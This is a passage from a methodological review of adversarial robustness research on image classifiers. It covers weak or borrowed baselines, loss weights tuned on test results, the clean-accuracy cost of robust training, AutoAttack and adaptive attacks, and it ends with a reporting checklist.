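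| Teymourian and colleagues, 2026 | Stated | No spread in the main-text tables | Best published settings, plus a search |
| Pan and Yao, 2026 | Stated | Three seeds, with standard deviations | Reimplemented with one recipe |

The first row is from *D2R* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which trains a WRN-34-10 together with a small guide network and penalizes differences between their outputs. Its network scores 54.65% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.69% for plain PGD training and 53.40% for TRADES. Liu and colleagues don't say where the scores for the other methods came from. The TRADES score matches, to two decimal places, one that Ghiasi and colleagues took from another paper in 2022. One of the other methods also has no PGD-50 result, which would be odd if Liu and colleagues had tested it themselves.

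At the same perturbation limit of 0.031, Pang and colleagues' retrained TRADES networks averaged 54.28% robust accuracy. Compared with these networks, the new method's lead over TRADES is 0.37 points instead of 1.25, which is too small to establish from one run. The new method may still balance clean and robust accuracy better, since its clean accuracy is 85.68%, about 1.6 points higher than Pang's TRADES network at 8/255.

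Liu and colleagues also chose their loss weights from a table of test results. Before they added a new way of generating the training attack, AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 51.69% to 54.04% across the table's five combinations of weights, and they kept the best one. This 2.35-point range is nearly twice the reported lead over TRADES, and they report no similar search for the competing methods. For one of the penalties, they chose the largest weight they tested, so an even larger one might have worked better.

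The paper reports different gains over LBGAT, the method it builds on, in its text and its tables. For CIFAR-100 under PGD-50, the gain is 2.47 points in the text but 0.39 in the table.

The A3 paper states its recipe clearly and says that it follows earlier work to make the comparison fair. Reusing the recipe makes its results comparable with those of similar modules, but it also carries a weak baseline from one paper to the next. The paper's ResNet-18 results include A3 and seven other additions to plain PGD training, published between 2021 and 2026. All eight score between 43.40% and 47.28% under AutoAttack, below Pang's plain network. Two of them, CAS and CIFS, are less robust than the paper's own baseline under AutoAttack, although they beat it under PGD-20.

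Some practices have improved. All four papers evaluate with AutoAttack, and the three that state a weight decay use 5e-4, whereas 13 of the 21 methods in Pang's 2020 survey used a lower value. Testing has become more uniform than training. Papers still differ in whether they repeat runs and how carefully they tune the methods they compare against.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust training usually report clean accuracy but not how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel calculated this gap for 186 networks on RobustBench, using several references. These are the average gaps in percentage points:

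| Ranking | Networks | Best ordinary network | Same or similar architecture | Exact architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 98 | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 20 | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 38 | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 30 | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

The best ordinary network is a useful reference for someone who could deploy any classifier. But measuring the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training requires an ordinary network with the same architecture, because otherwise the gap includes the advantage of a better architecture. Bunzel had exact matches for only 90 of the 186 networks and used a related architecture for another 94, which can distort the result. For WRN-70-16, the substitute is WRN-40-8, which has 95.34% clean accuracy, although WRN-28-10 reaches 96% and is also smaller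 than WRN-70-16. The estimated loss for WRN-70-16 is therefore probably too low. In one case, a robust WRN-70-16 appears to be 0.17 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

The training recipe also affects these references. Bunzel took them from published papers and public code, and for ImageNet deliberately used weights from an older recipe instead of an improved one. Comparing a robust network trained with a modern recipe to an ordinary network trained with an old one would understate the accuracy lost to robust training. Training both networks with the same data, augmentation and number of epochs would avoid this.

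Reporting how much clean accuracy a method loses would also make the baselines at the start of this section easier to interpret. An ordinary ResNet-18 reaches 93.02% clean accuracy. Pang's network falls 10.5 points below that, and Pan and Yao's, which is less robust, falls 7.7 points below. Bunzel recommends reporting clean and robust accuracy separately instead of combining them into one score, because the right balance depends on how people will use the classifier.

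### Advice on attacks and untested assumptions

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses. They advise researchers to state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, to check that the attack has converged, and to release code and trained weights. Above all, they recommend adaptive attacks, which researchers design for the defense they are testing. AutoAttack automates some of this work but can't cover every new defense.

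Croce and colleagues also cite Carlini's criticism of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for averaging results over several attacks. Suppose one attack fools a network on images 1 to 4 of a set of ten, and another fools it on images 3 to 6. The network's accuracy is 60% under each attack, so the average is 60%. An attacker who can try both fools the network on six images, which reduces its accuracy to 40%, the figure AutoAttack's rule would give.

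Following this advice gives a more reliable score for each network. It doesn't show whether two networks received equal training.

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reviewed nine sources on evaluation and listed eight assumptions that they rely on without testing. Three are especially relevant here:

- A fixed set of attacks is enough to establish safety.
- TRADES is stable with its default settings.
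- The trained weights on a leaderboard match the published code.

Talluri considers the first the most serious, since a new attack could change an entire ranking. There is less evidence against the second, because the masked gradients in TRADES appeared mostly when $\beta$ was below its usual value of 6. For the third, Talluri gives no example of weights that don't match their code.

Talluri also tested ten RobustBench networks with other kinds of perturbation. On average, their accuracy under the most damaging kind was 23.5 points lower than under the $\ell_\infty$ attack. (The abstract describes 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case accuracy, but the detailed results give 11.2 points for that gap.) A drop is expected because these networks were trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, but a method's lead under AutoAttack at 8/255 still only shows that it does better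 against one type of attack.

The *AUTO-ART* software includes a quick check for gradient masking, but the evidence that it works is weak. The check treats a large average gradient as a warning sign, even though the scaling problem that Croce and Hein found makes gradients vanish. Among the ten networks, it flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy, so it may be detecting low robustness instead of masking.

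### A short checklist

- **Retrain the plain baseline and compare it with the best published score for the same network.** A3 beat its own baseline but not Pang's plain network.
- **Report the settings that the code actually used, for both methods.** Different weight decays reversed the order of plain training and TRADES, and the TRADES paper gave the wrong number of epochs.
- **Give both methods the same tuning budget, and choose settings on validation images.** The gain from adaptive weight decay shrank once each method had its best training length.
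- **Report the best and last checkpoints.** Self-supervision beat plain training at the end but lost to it with early stopping.
- **Test with AutoAttack, and add an adaptive attack if the method could affect gradients.** The single-step method SSAT looked far more robust under PGD-50 than under AutoAttack.
- **Publish the result of every run.** The average for ELLE hid one run that had almost no robustness.
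- **Compare methods at equal network size and with the same training images.** Almost half of Gowal and colleagues' improvement with extra images came from a larger network.
- **Report clean accuracy next to robust accuracy, with an ordinarily trained network as a reference.** Part of TRADES's lead over plain PGD training may come from giving up clean accuracy.
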